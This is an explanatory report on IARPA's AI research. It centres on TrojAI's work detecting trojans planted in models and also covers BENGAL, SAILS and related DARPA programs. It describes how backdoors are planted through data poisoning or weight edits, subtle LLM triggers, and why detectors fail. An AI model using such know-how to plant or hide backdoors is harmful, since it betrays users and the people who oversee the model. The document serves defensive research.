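# IARPA's artificial intelligence research and its work on securing AI

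## What is IARPA, and what has it funded AI to do?

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the research funding agency of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US government organisations that make up the intelligence community. IARPA pays universities, companies and national laboratories to work on problems that the intelligence community faces. Artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects, alongside quantum computing and synthetic biology. Most of its AI research has been on software that helps people collect and analyse intelligence by searching speech in foreign languages, picking out events in video or forecasting unrest. Since 2019 IARPA has also funded research on whether AI systems can be trusted.

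ODNI set the agency up in 2007. IARPA's *Our Mission* cites the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence community's wish for an equivalent of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Steven Nixon, IARPA's first acting director, gave a more practical reason in AFCEA's *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*. He said that agencies busy with the war on terrorism had to choose between current operations and long-term research, and always chose operations. ODNI therefore merged research units from the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the CIA to keep them away from daily demands. The first permanent director, Lisa Porter, arrived from NASA in early 2008 (ODNI, *DNI Names First Director of IARPA*, 2008). She told IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A With* that the agency had no interest in "the near-term,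 the low-hanging fruit", which is close to the opposite of what the 2025 reorganisation asked of it.

### How a program runs

IARPA hires program managers for three to five years, and each candidate has to propose a program and defend it by answering the Heilmeier questions, which a former DARPA director wrote. IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them: what the candidate wants to do, how people do it now, what is new, what difference success would make, how long it will take and what it will cost, and what the "mid-term and final exams" will be. The manager then holds a Proposers' Day, where researchers comment on the plan, and publishes a broad agency announcement (BAA), which describes the problem and invites proposals. Several teams, called performers, usually win contracts for the same problem and compete on it. A separate test and evaluation team builds the tests and scores the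 performers, and funding for each later phase depends partly on the scores.

Jason Matheny, who became IARPA's director in 2015, told Trajectory Magazine (*Quantum Leaps*) that about a quarter of a program's budget goes to independent testing, or around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program. That implies a total budget near $10 million a year. He repeated the one-quarter figure in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). He estimated that about 20 percent of programs, and as many as half of the individual research efforts, fail to reach a solution. He thought a failure rate of 10 percent would mean the agency was choosing problems that were too easy.

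IARPA says it helps move research results to the agencies, which then decide on operational use. It does not put technology into the field itself. According to Heiligman's *HECTOR Proposers' Day Brief* (2017), 70 percent of completed research had "transitioned" to government partners. The briefing does not define "transitioned", which could cover anything from a tool in daily use to code that an agency received and shelved.

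### Capability, security and assurance

A capability program uses or improves AI to collect or analyse intelligence. In AI security and AI assurance, the AI system itself is the object of study. AI security means protecting an AI system against people who try to corrupt, mislead or steal it, or to extract its data. AI assurance means producing evidence that an AI system behaves as intended, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

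Odin, a biometrics program that began around 2016, is an early and partial example of security work. Its manager wanted a computer to recognise when an adversary was trying to defeat a face, fingerprint or iris check, Trajectory Magazine reported. An example of assurance is testing a document search system on a thousand queries its builders have never seen and counting its errors. Nobody is trying to fool the system, but the error count helps show how far an analyst can rely on it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, so a face matcher may be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still accept a mask.

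### What the capability programs were for

Language has been IARPA's steadiest interest in AI. Babel, which started in 2011, built keyword search for recorded telephone speech and covered 26 languages by its end. Carl Rubino, the program manager for Babel's successor, writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that Babel teams showed they could build an effective search for a new language in one week. BETTER aimed to extract finer detail from foreign-language text, identifying who did what to whom and when.

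For video and imagery, Aladdin made large collections of video searchable, DIVA detected activities across several cameras at once, and CORE3D built three-dimensional models of places from satellite data. IARPA's early forecasting work relied more on people than on machines. In its BAA for ACE, IARPA (2010) sought better probability forecasts by pooling the judgments of many scattered analysts, using data on each forecaster's habits of judgment. Later work relied on machine learning, as in the Mercury Challenge, where entrants had to predict civil unrest and military activity in the Middle East and North Africa.

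In biometrics, IARPA funded Janus, a program on face recognition, and Nail-to-Nail, a prize challenge on fingerprint capture. Its biology programs include FELIX, which looks for signs that someone has engineered an organism, and Fun GCAT, which sorts DNA sequences by function and by the threat they might pose. MICrONS studied the brain's algorithms to try to improve machine learning.

### MATERIAL, from query to score

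MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language) is an example of IARPA's program model, and its teams and testers published many of its details. It started in October 2017 with four teams, led by Johns Hopkins University, Raytheon BBN Technologies, Columbia University and the University of Southern California. The teams eventually covered nine languages (IARPA, 2021).

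The user is an analyst who reads only English. *Corpora for Cross-Language Information Retrieval in Six Less-Resourced Languages* (Zavorin, Bills and colleagues, 2020) gives sample queries. One is "prisoner, bribery". A foreign document is relevant if it contains equivalents of both words anywhere, so a news bulletin with one item on escaped prisoners and another on a mayor accused of bribery qualifies. Some queries specify which meaning of a word is wanted. For example, a query for "fly" as an insect excludes a text about kiwis being unable to fly. Others specify a topic, such as violence in Sudan. The system searches roughly 10,000 text documents and 3,000 recordings, returns the ones it rates relevant, and adds to each a short English summary that shows why it matched.

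The task was hard because training data was scarce. For each of the first six languages, the teams received 800,000 words of translated text and between 77 and 180 hours of telephone conversation, but the test also contained blogs and broadcasts. Teams could not hire speakers of the languages, and only the testers knew which language came next.

Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, explain how the University of Southern California's system, SARAL, coped. A single machine translation often picks one synonym and loses the others, so SARAL works with probabilities. For every English query word and every foreign sentence it estimates the chance that the two are related. It draws on a neural network that places English words and foreign text in one shared mathematical space, on tables of likely word translations, and on several translation programs run side by side.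 For a phrase, SARAL multiplies the chances of its words. A document matches the phrase if at least one of its sentences does:

P(document matches) = 1 − product over all sentences of (1 − P(sentence matches))

If the query has several phrases, SARAL multiplies again. It then sorts the documents by probability, calculates the expected test score at every possible cut-off, and returns every document above the cut-off with the highest expected score.

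The test score is the Actual Query Weighted Value (AQWV), the average over all queries of

QV = 1 − (P_miss + β × P_FA)

where P_miss is the share of relevant documents that the system failed to return, P_FA is the share of irrelevant documents that it returned by mistake, and β sets the price of a false alarm. A perfect system scores 1 and a system that returns nothing scores 0. The usual β of 40 looks severe, but irrelevant documents vastly outnumber relevant ones. The Lithuanian text collection had 10,203 documents, and at the program's average rate about 17 of them would be relevant to a given query. A system that found 14 of the 17 and returned 20 wrong documents would score 1 − (0.176 + 40 × 0.00196), or about 0.75. One miss costs as much as some 15 false alarms.

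The best published scores for retrieval, from Zavorin and colleagues for the first five languages and Agarwal and colleagues for the last three, are these:

| Language | β | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 20 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Tagalog | 20 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Somali | 40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Lithuanian | 40 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Bulgarian | 40 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Farsi | 40 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Kazakh | 40 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
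| Georgian | 40 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the scoring, and its *Option Period 2 Evaluation Plan for the IARPA MATERIAL Program* (2021) lists a target of 0.6 for the final phase, which covered Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. Agarwal and colleagues report results for three teams. All three beat the target in every language, for both text and speech, and SARAL came first in five of the six comparisons. These figures are fairly strong evidence because the scored queries were closed to the teams and no human could intervene in a run.

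The changes from the top of the table to the bottom, however, don't reflect progress alone. The testers changed β after the first two languages, and in the final phase they used a modified formula and drew the text from web crawls. The amount of usable data also varies by language. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021), a survey of the field, cites a finding by Rubino that the differences in MATERIAL's results were much more closely related to the amount of training data than to the similarity between the languages.

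A system can also score high when most of the documents it returns are irrelevant. In the Lithuanian example, a system that found all 17 relevant documents and added 38 irrelevant ones would still score 0.85. The English summaries were meant to address this. Human judges read each summary and decided whether the document was relevant, and their decisions fed into a second score. For Kazakh and Georgian, NIST raised β in that second score from 40 to 600. With β at 600, in a collection like the Lithuanian one, a false alarm lowers the score about as much as a miss.

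IARPA reported that scientists at a Johns Hopkins summer workshop in 2021 had used MATERIAL's models and lessons to build search tools for Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Rubino said then that the approach "should soon be" a standard tool for analysts, which suggests it was not one yet.

### The list of December 2020

In December 2020, IARPA's website listed 18 research programs and prize challenges that "either leverage or improve" AI and machine learning, according to a copy of the page in a University of North Texas web archive. Five concerned video or satellite imagery, and three concerned foreign-language text and speech. Others ranged from inspecting computer chips to using sensor data to predict how well a person will do a job.

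Two entries are about computer security. CAUSE used machine learning to predict cyber-attacks, and VirtUE used it to detect unusual activity on a user's computer. Both applied AI to protecting ordinary networks or machines, and no entry is about securing an AI model. TrojAI, IARPA's program to detect hidden behaviour planted in AI models, is not among the entries, although it had begun in 2019.

That absence is weak evidence of what IARPA cared about, because the page may have been out of date. The entry for MATERIAL still described algorithms that "will be developed", three years after the teams started work. The list also omits three capability programs, Babel, Janus and Odin.

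### Capability work from 2021 to 2024

IARPA continued to start new capability programs after TrojAI began. FedTech's *IARPA Explores AI to Reimagine Physical Safety and Combat Disinformation* (2022) describes HIATUS, which identifies the author of a text from habits of style and also looks for ways to rewrite a text so that those habits no longer identify the author. ODNI announced the launch of HAYSTAC in *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). HAYSTAC models normal human movement so that software can flag abnormal movement. The test outlined in IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2026) is to simulate the movements of a population, insert a particular activity and see whether a system can separate that activity from the rest.

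REASON points out evidence that an analyst has not considered in a draft report and helps to show which explanation has the strongest support, according to IARPA's *REASON*. Video LINCS, another research program listed on IARPA's website, aims to recognise the same person or vehicle in footage from unconnected cameras. WRIVA uses very few images to build photorealistic models of a site that a user can move through, as IARPA's *Leadership* explains.

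### What is public about the money

The number of programs is a poor measure of IARPA's spending, which is mostly secret. IARPA's overall budget is classified, as are some of its programs. ODNI publishes one total for the whole National Intelligence Program, $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, and its *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) rules out any further disclosure except for unclassified appropriations. ODNI's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget Justification* (2010), released with deletions after a freedom of information request, places IARPA in the Community Management Account. The document's table of contents lists budget exhibits for IARPA, but the released text omits them.

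There is no published figure for IARPA's spending on AI or its split between capability and security. Some individual contracts are public, such as a $21 million contract that a consortium signed in 2016 to map the brain for MICrONS.

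## Which programs tried to secure AI, and what did they find?

IARPA has announced three programs on the security of AI systems. TrojAI, which looked for hidden behaviour planted in AI models, ran from 2020 to 2024 and is the only one with a full public account. BENGAL, on the weaknesses of large language models (LLMs), began in 2026, and its teams have published little so far. SAILS, on attacks that extract private training data, may never have started.

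### TrojAI and the threat of planted behaviour

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their military fatigues. An adversary could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The model would work normally on everyone else, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem unless the test pictures happened to include the patch.

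The most common way to plant a trojan is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer, and the model learns that pairing along with its real task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, cites research on language models in which poisoning only 0.1 percent of the training text was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. An attacker with access to the finished model can also plant a trojan by directly changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

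TrojAI had teams examine finished models and estimate the probability that each contained a trojan. It mostly left aside the obvious defence of checking the training data, because modern datasets are too large and too public for anyone to inspect in full. Many organisations also adapt a model they bought or downloaded and never see its data.

IARPA presented the plan to researchers in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. The U.S. Army Research Office, its partner in the call, expected the effort to last two years. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and the repair of trojaned models. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four teams, which finished in December 2024. The testers came from NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute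 and Sandia National Laboratories.

### How a test round worked

The first round, in June 2020, used 1,200 image classifiers. In the early rounds, the testers made training pictures by pasting an object such as a traffic sign onto a street scene. To plant a trojan, they added a coloured polygon to some signs and changed those signs' labels, so the model would mistake one kind of sign for another whenever the polygon was present. They often added the polygon to other kinds of sign too, but kept those labels correct. The model then had to learn the combination of sign and polygon, which is harder to detect than a polygon that changes every answer.

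The testers released 1,000 of the models for the teams to study and kept back 100 for the official test and another 100 in reserve. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needs, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on its own machines with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Reese and colleagues explain that the teams were not sent the test models because people could have examined them by hand, and the program wanted an automatic tool.

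The main score was ROC-AUC. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one:

ROC-AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model

Fifty trojaned and 50 clean models form 2,500 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and a detector that orders 2,250 of them correctly scores 0.9. Guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Because the score measures only the ordering, a buyer would still have to choose the probability above which to reject a model, and accept some false alarms or missed trojans.

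The testers built 19,264 models for the program's rounds, roughly half of them trojaned. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and LLMs. The triggers also became more varied, including a sepia tint over the whole image and a patch on a zebra that made an object detector miss that zebra but still find the rest of the herd.

### Two ways to find a trojan

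The teams converged on two methods. One, weight analysis, involves looking for statistical traces of a trojan in the model's weights without running the model. A team first calculates summary statistics for the weights of each model in a reference collection of clean and trojaned models. Because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, some detectors sort the weights beforehand to make different models comparable. The team then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups and applies it to the suspect model.

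This is fast, and it worked best on small models. In a large model, the trojan changes the weights too little to stand out. The method also works less well with few reference models, which would be a problem for a buyer with a single unfamiliar model. The test design may also have helped the method. In later rounds, the testers planted trojans in models that someone else had already trained, which shifted the weights very little from their common starting point. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection simpler in some ways, especially for weight analysis.

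Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the detector picks a possible wrong answer and adds a patch of arbitrary pixels to a set of pictures. It calculates which small changes to the pixels would push the model further toward that answer, makes them and repeats. If a small patch reliably produces the wrong answer, the model is suspect. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. A method called PICCOLO gets around this by searching over a numerical representation of words, which it can adjust gradually.

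Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But it needs far more computing than weight analysis, and many versions assume that the trigger is a compact patch, which rules out triggers such as a tint over the whole image. The recovered trigger can also be hard for a person to recognise. The testers tried to make recovered triggers clearer by redrawing them with an image generator, and entered the results in a 2024 competition where 100 people had to pick each trigger from eight options. While 92 percent correctly identified a clownfish patch, only 5 percent identified a wood-grain texture, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

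### The language model results

In February 2024, IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* reported that models "can be trojaned with relative ease" but that detection could be harder in larger ones. That April, the top four detectors in the program's first LLM round all scored 1.0 on the official test, which seemed to contradict the concern about larger models.

That test had only 12 models, and its trojans were unusually easy to find. Every trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The models also tended to reveal their triggers. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given only the first. The testers later moved to subtler trojans, including one that made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to the question.

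The Software Engineering Institute's testers checked how much the detectors relied on strong trojans. They ran the same four detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round because their triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about chance. An attacker might accept an unreliable trojan if the system will see the trigger many times or has many users.

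Detection fell less in the same check on an August 2023 round, which used smaller question-answering models. The weaker trojans there worked much less well than the official ones, but the median detector lost less than 0.05 in ROC-AUC, so a weak trojan is not always hard to detect. The LLM tests used too few models to give precise estimates of either the perfect scores or the fall to chance, but the fall is a good reason not to treat a score of 1.0 as proof that trojan detection is solved for LLMs.

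Another experiment asked whether a trojan leaves a trace inside a language model while it is active. The testers fed 40 models text with and without the trigger and recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last word of the text after each layer of processing. They averaged the states in which the trojan was active, averaged the rest, and used the difference as a detector, known as a linear probe:

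score = (average active state − average inactive state) · new state

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so a high score means the new state resembles the active ones. In one version, the texts without the trigger ended in the trigger's last word, so that the probe could not rely on detecting that word.

The probe's mean ROC-AUC was 0.935, using the best layer for each trojan. The score depended mostly on how the testers had planted the trojan. It averaged 0.998 when the training examples put the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when they put it at a random later point. Performance levelled off after about the fourth layer, which suggests that the model represents the trojan in its early layers. The experiment is useful for understanding trojans, but building the probe required examples of the trigger, which a defender facing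 an unknown trojan would not have.

### False alarms, overfitting and repair

Some clean models behave as if someone had planted a trojan in them. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". They caused persistent false alarms, although the teams developed filters that removed some of them. A natural trojan may be reason enough for a buyer to reject a model. The false alarms matter much more to an intelligence agency that wants to know whether an adversary has tampered with a model, because a positive result could come from either sabotage or poor training.

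The detectors also overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a round's training models along with the signs of a trojan. Many worked well on a new model architecture but were very sensitive to how the testers had trained the models, such as the number of passes through the data. This sensitivity is a serious weakness in practice, because an attacker chooses the training settings and the defender may never learn them. Adapting a method from images to language took substantial extra work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team, but the gains from combining did not carry over consistently to the reserve models.

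The teams worked on repair mainly in the last year. They tried rejecting inputs that seemed to contain a trigger, cleaning the inputs, and retraining the model to remove the trojan. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, the program manager and first author of the final report, described distillation as fairly reliable for removing some triggers. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the original, ideally picking up its useful behaviour but not the trojan. But according to the final report, none of the repair methods can guarantee that a trojan is gone, and repair reduces accuracy somewhat even if the model was clean to begin with.

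According to the final report, the tests did not cover speech models, language models above seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), advanced reasoning models or AI agents. The size limit is approximate, because elsewhere the report says the largest model tested had nine billion parameters. Either figure is small compared with the tens and hundreds of billions of parameters in the models whose growth, according to the report, was outpacing the defences.

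Reese told SIGNAL Media that TrojAI had a "massive scientific impact". He cited more than 150 publications and said that researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the program, had used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. Outsiders' use of the data is better evidence of impact than the publication count, which measures output. But the claim comes from the program's own manager, and according to the final report, IARPA had hoped to involve outside researchers more than it did.

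There is less evidence of practical impact. Reese expressed hope for commercial "anti-virus" software for AI or an independent body that would certify models. The final report has a section on commercial and governmental impact, but it names no agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector. Its executive summary says that LLMs make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That judgment is much bleaker than the April 2024 leaderboard suggests, but it is more believable because the leaderboard test was small and the triggers were leaky.

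### BENGAL

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is smaller and less structured than TrojAI. IARPA calls it a "super seedling", which *BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023) describes as two 12-month phases, the second optional, with at most $4 million for each team. The aim is to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt" and perhaps justify a full program later. Each team proposes its own project, measures and targets instead of working on shared tasks, and an independent team checks the results. This suits a fast-moving subject, but unlike TrojAI, BENGAL will not compare rival methods on the same hidden test.

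In IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023), the stated goal was technology that would serve as an analog to "virus scan" software for LLMs. The comparison fits only part of the program, which originally had four subjects:

- **Bias.** Teams would measure slants in a model's answers and use LLMs to show analysts other perspectives on an event.
- **Hallucination.** Teams would detect false statements without also blocking sound inferences. A system that only quotes trusted documents makes fewer things up, but it cannot draw a conclusion that the documents do not state.
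- **Sensitive information.** Several harmless facts can reveal a secret when someone puts them together. Teams would recognise a series of questions that is heading that way, or make a model "unlearn" particular information.
- **Poisoned sources.** Teams would judge how reliable a source is and extract what is true from biased or malicious ones.

The last two are largely AI security, while work on hallucination is AI assurance. Under IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), teams cannot use classified data and must simulate a setting where only some users may see sensitive material.

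BENGAL started later than planned. McKinnon, then its program manager, planned a kick-off in summer 2024, and Hansen (2024), in *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*, reported that IARPA had chosen the teams and that the program had begun that year. But IARPA's current program page, *BENGAL*, describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026. It lists Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California as the lead organisations, and Los Alamos National Laboratory as tester. Bias is no longer among the subjects, although it is still in the program's name. The page does not explain the delay or the removal of bias. If the 2023 funding limit still applies, the five teams can receive at most $20 million in total.

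The program is still running. In June 2026, *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) described continuing work by researchers at Columbia and the University of Illinois. In one line of research, they track how consistent a model's answers remain under different randomness settings, to separate stable knowledge from lucky guesses. They say that this works better than a standard measure of uncertainty, but that no method can yet detect a model that is confidently wrong at every setting. They also found that LLMs agree more readily with earlier statements in a conversation when those are attributed to humans. Adams gives no figures for either finding.

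*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind paper partly funded by BENGAL, describes a detector of AI-written text that gives reasons a person can check. The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. A second AI model writes a short description of each feature, and the detector keeps only the features whose descriptions accurately predict when they are active. On text similar to its training data, the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.998 for an ordinary neural detector. On one less familiar collection, it scored 0.953 and the neural detector scored 0.856. The work could help an analyst judge a source, but it does not address protecting a language model from attack.

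Another paper, *NSF-SciFy* (2025), acknowledges the same IARPA contract and is about extracting scientific claims from grant records. Neither paper tests a defence against poisoned inputs or secrets leaking, so there is little basis yet for judging BENGAL as a security program.

### SAILS

SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), TrojAI's companion program, dealt with attackers who use a model to learn about its training data, whereas TrojAI dealt with attackers who corrupt the model. IARPA scheduled a joint event for the two programs on February 26, 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA announces Proposers’ Day for SAILS, TrojAI* (2019).

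Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* (2018) describes two attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs training data from the model, such as recognisable features of a face used to train a face recognition system. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. That alone can harm the person if, for example, everyone in the set has the same illness. SAILS teams were to defend speech, text and image models against attackers with full knowledge of the model and attackers with almost none. The defences also had to preserve the model's accuracy and speed.

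IARPA planned to run SAILS from November 2019 to December 2021. In spring 2019, IARPA's director, Stacey Dixon, described a program with the same aim, but Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering* does not name the program. She wanted to ensure that nobody could take a face recognition algorithm and "recreate the faces that were in the database".

No contract award, research team, result or cancellation notice for SAILS has come to light. SAILS is not on IARPA's December 2020 list of AI programs, but neither is TrojAI. IARPA may have dropped SAILS before awarding any contracts, or it may have funded work that it never publicised.

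## How does IARPA's work fit with NIST, DARPA and intelligence community strategy?

NIST is IARPA's best-documented government partner in AI. It builds tests for IARPA programs and scores the teams. DARPA funds research on similar problems for the military, mostly in parallel with IARPA. Federal policy leaves the security of the intelligence agencies' AI to ODNI, the heads of the agencies and the National Security Agency (NSA). The two presidential memoranda on the subject since 2024 don't mention IARPA, and neither does ODNI's directive on AI.

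### NIST as scorer

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, began working for IARPA well before TrojAI. It scored the search systems in MATERIAL. In 2018 it joined IARPA in a challenge to improve face recognition by combining the output of several algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA looks to industry for help identifying tampering with AI systems*.

TrojAI has the fullest public record. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists a preliminary round and then 27 more between June 2020 and December 2024. Reese and colleagues report that the testers also trained 28,235 models that they left out of those rounds, either because the models missed the accuracy criteria or because they were surplus. Few research teams have the resources to build a test on that scale themselves.

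NIST ran the teams' software on government computers without having checked the code, so it required each team to name a contact at its institution and ran every submission in a separate virtual machine. Teams could use a small practice server to find crashes before the official test. The official test also required detectors to be able to retrain themselves on a new collection of models, so that IARPA would get reusable software as well as a score.

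When the first round ended, NIST checked the detectors on the reserve models and found that several teams still met the program's target. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) then announced the release of the test and reserve models, which let outsiders repeat the work.

The scorer also chooses what counts as success. At first, NIST ranked detectors by average cross-entropy loss. For each model, this is

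loss = −ln(probability that the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that gives a trojaned model a 90 percent chance of being trojaned incurs a loss of 0.11, while one that gives it a 1 percent chance incurs a loss of 4.6. A few confident mistakes can therefore ruin an otherwise good result. The program later also gave weight to ROC-AUC, which was fairer to teams whose detectors ranked models well but scaled their probabilities badly. But a buyer deciding whether to reject a particular model needs probabilities that match how often such models are actually trojaned.

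Separating the scorer from the performers matters because funding is at stake. A team that scored its own work could choose easy models or adjust its detector after seeing the answers.

NIST was independent of the teams but not of the program. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) described TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and the Johns Hopkins laboratory, and presented a baseline detection method alongside the tests. NIST staff also wrote the final report with IARPA's program manager, so the report's assessment of the program is not an outside review. The scores are still good evidence of which detectors worked better on NIST's models.

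### CAISI has a different job

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most capable commercial models to see what they can do, including whether they could help someone mount a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. In TrojAI, by contrast, NIST scored detectors and used AI models only to test them.

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The memorandum also required agencies to do their own evaluations of models they wanted to use for national security, so an intelligence agency could not rely on the institute's tests alone before giving a model to its analysts.

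President Trump has since rescinded NSM-25, but the distinction is still useful because a finding that a model cannot help build a weapon is no evidence that its weights are free of trojans.

### DARPA's parallel work

DARPA serves the armed forces while IARPA serves the intelligence agencies, so DARPA's AI security research leans toward systems for soldiers, ships and aircraft. The military also has far more money for AI. ODNI's 2019 AI strategy described the intelligence community's AI investment as a fraction of the Defense Department's.

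DARPA opened GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to researchers in February 2019, the same month as TrojAI's Proposers' Day. GARD dealt with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters so that a model trained without tampering gets them wrong. For example, an attacker might stick a printed, patterned patch on a vehicle to confuse an object detector. TrojAI dealt with attackers who tamper with the model itself before anyone uses it.

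GARD's teams studied why models are vulnerable and looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack. The program's most visible products are Armory, a public testbed that runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a public collection of more than 1,000 photographs of adversarial patches in real scenes. GARD wound down in 2024, when DARPA was passing the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

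Researchers in TrojAI and GARD had a technical reason to talk to each other. Reese and colleagues explain that when a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch may be either a trojan or an adversarial example. TrojAI's testers therefore tried to make their models resistant to adversarial examples, the problem GARD studied. This scientific overlap does not show that the agencies planned the programs together.

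SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA started in 2025, is closer to operations. It aims to build a model "red team", a group that plays the attacker, to assess military AI systems in realistic conditions. The team is meant to combine attacks on the AI model with physical, cyber and electronic warfare techniques. TrojAI, by contrast, tested models on their own, without the vehicles or networks around them. SABER's most useful findings would be weaknesses in working military systems, which DARPA has good reason to keep secret, so outsiders will probably never be able to compare its results with TrojAI's.

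The newest effort is AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation developed in close collaboration with CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced it on June 1, 2026, with a report that sets 15 research challenges in three areas:

- **Interpretability:** making a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people who operate it.
- **Control:** producing verifiable evidence that a model stays within set limits, and preparing for human control of more capable systems.
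- **Adversarial robustness:** building AI that keeps working under deliberate attack.

Universities will lead the projects, with access to computing power and models on the scale that leading AI companies use. Starting in summer 2026, a nonprofit was to run the forum that funds and manages the work. The program will revisit the challenges every six months. DARPA wants the research to lay the "scientific foundations" of robustness, which suggests that GARD did not solve the central problem.

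The public record does not name IARPA as a participant in AI Forge or show that it funds or manages the research. Chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped to agree on the challenges. ODNI may have been among those agencies, but the announcement does not list them.

The one hint of a closer link with DARPA is in the TrojAI final report, which mentions that "other programs at DARPA and IARPA" were looking to continue TrojAI's work. The report does not name these programs, and they may not be joint ones.

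### The AIM strategy of 2019

ODNI's first public plan for AI across the intelligence agencies was *The AIM Initiative* (short for "Augmenting Intelligence using Machines"). It mainly addressed the concern that data was growing faster than the workforce that had to interpret it. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that, at the current pace of collection, the agency would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037.

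The strategy divided investment into four horizons:

- **Immediate and ongoing:** shared data, computing power, and intelligence about other countries' AI.
- **Short term:** adopting commercial and open-source AI that does one specific task.
- **Medium term:** AI assurance, and "multimodal" AI that combines sources such as intercepted audio and satellite imagery.
- **Long term:** basic research on "sense-making", meaning systems that understand information in context.

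The medium-term label for assurance is a little misleading. That objective's title mentions assurance, but the main text under it covers only multimodal AI. A specific commitment to research AI assurance, "especially vulnerabilities and standards", appears under the immediate work, and ODNI wanted the agencies to address assurance in all four horizons.

ODNI wanted intelligence agencies to buy what industry already made well and to invest in areas where companies had little incentive to, such as adversarial AI and AI assurance. It also argued that fooling an AI system takes much less effort than building one, and that the leading machine-learning software had been written for science without considering cyber security. TrojAI fits this reasoning closely.

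But ODNI did not assign the assurance research to IARPA. The strategy mentions IARPA as one of several partners that could help the agencies find technology to adopt, and as an example of an organisation that runs open challenges.

IARPA was also planning TrojAI before ODNI published its strategy, so the program did not begin as a response to that publication. IARPA presented TrojAI to industry in December 2018 and asked for comments by January 4. By then it had specified that a detector should scan about 1,000 models a day with no human help, Biometric Update reported. ODNI released the strategy on January 16, 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI*.

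The strategy could still have had some influence before its release. Sue Gordon, then ODNI's second-in-command, discussed it at a conference in August 2018. A label inside the published file, "092518", may mean the text dates from September 25 of that year. IARPA is part of ODNI, so its managers could have seen a draft.

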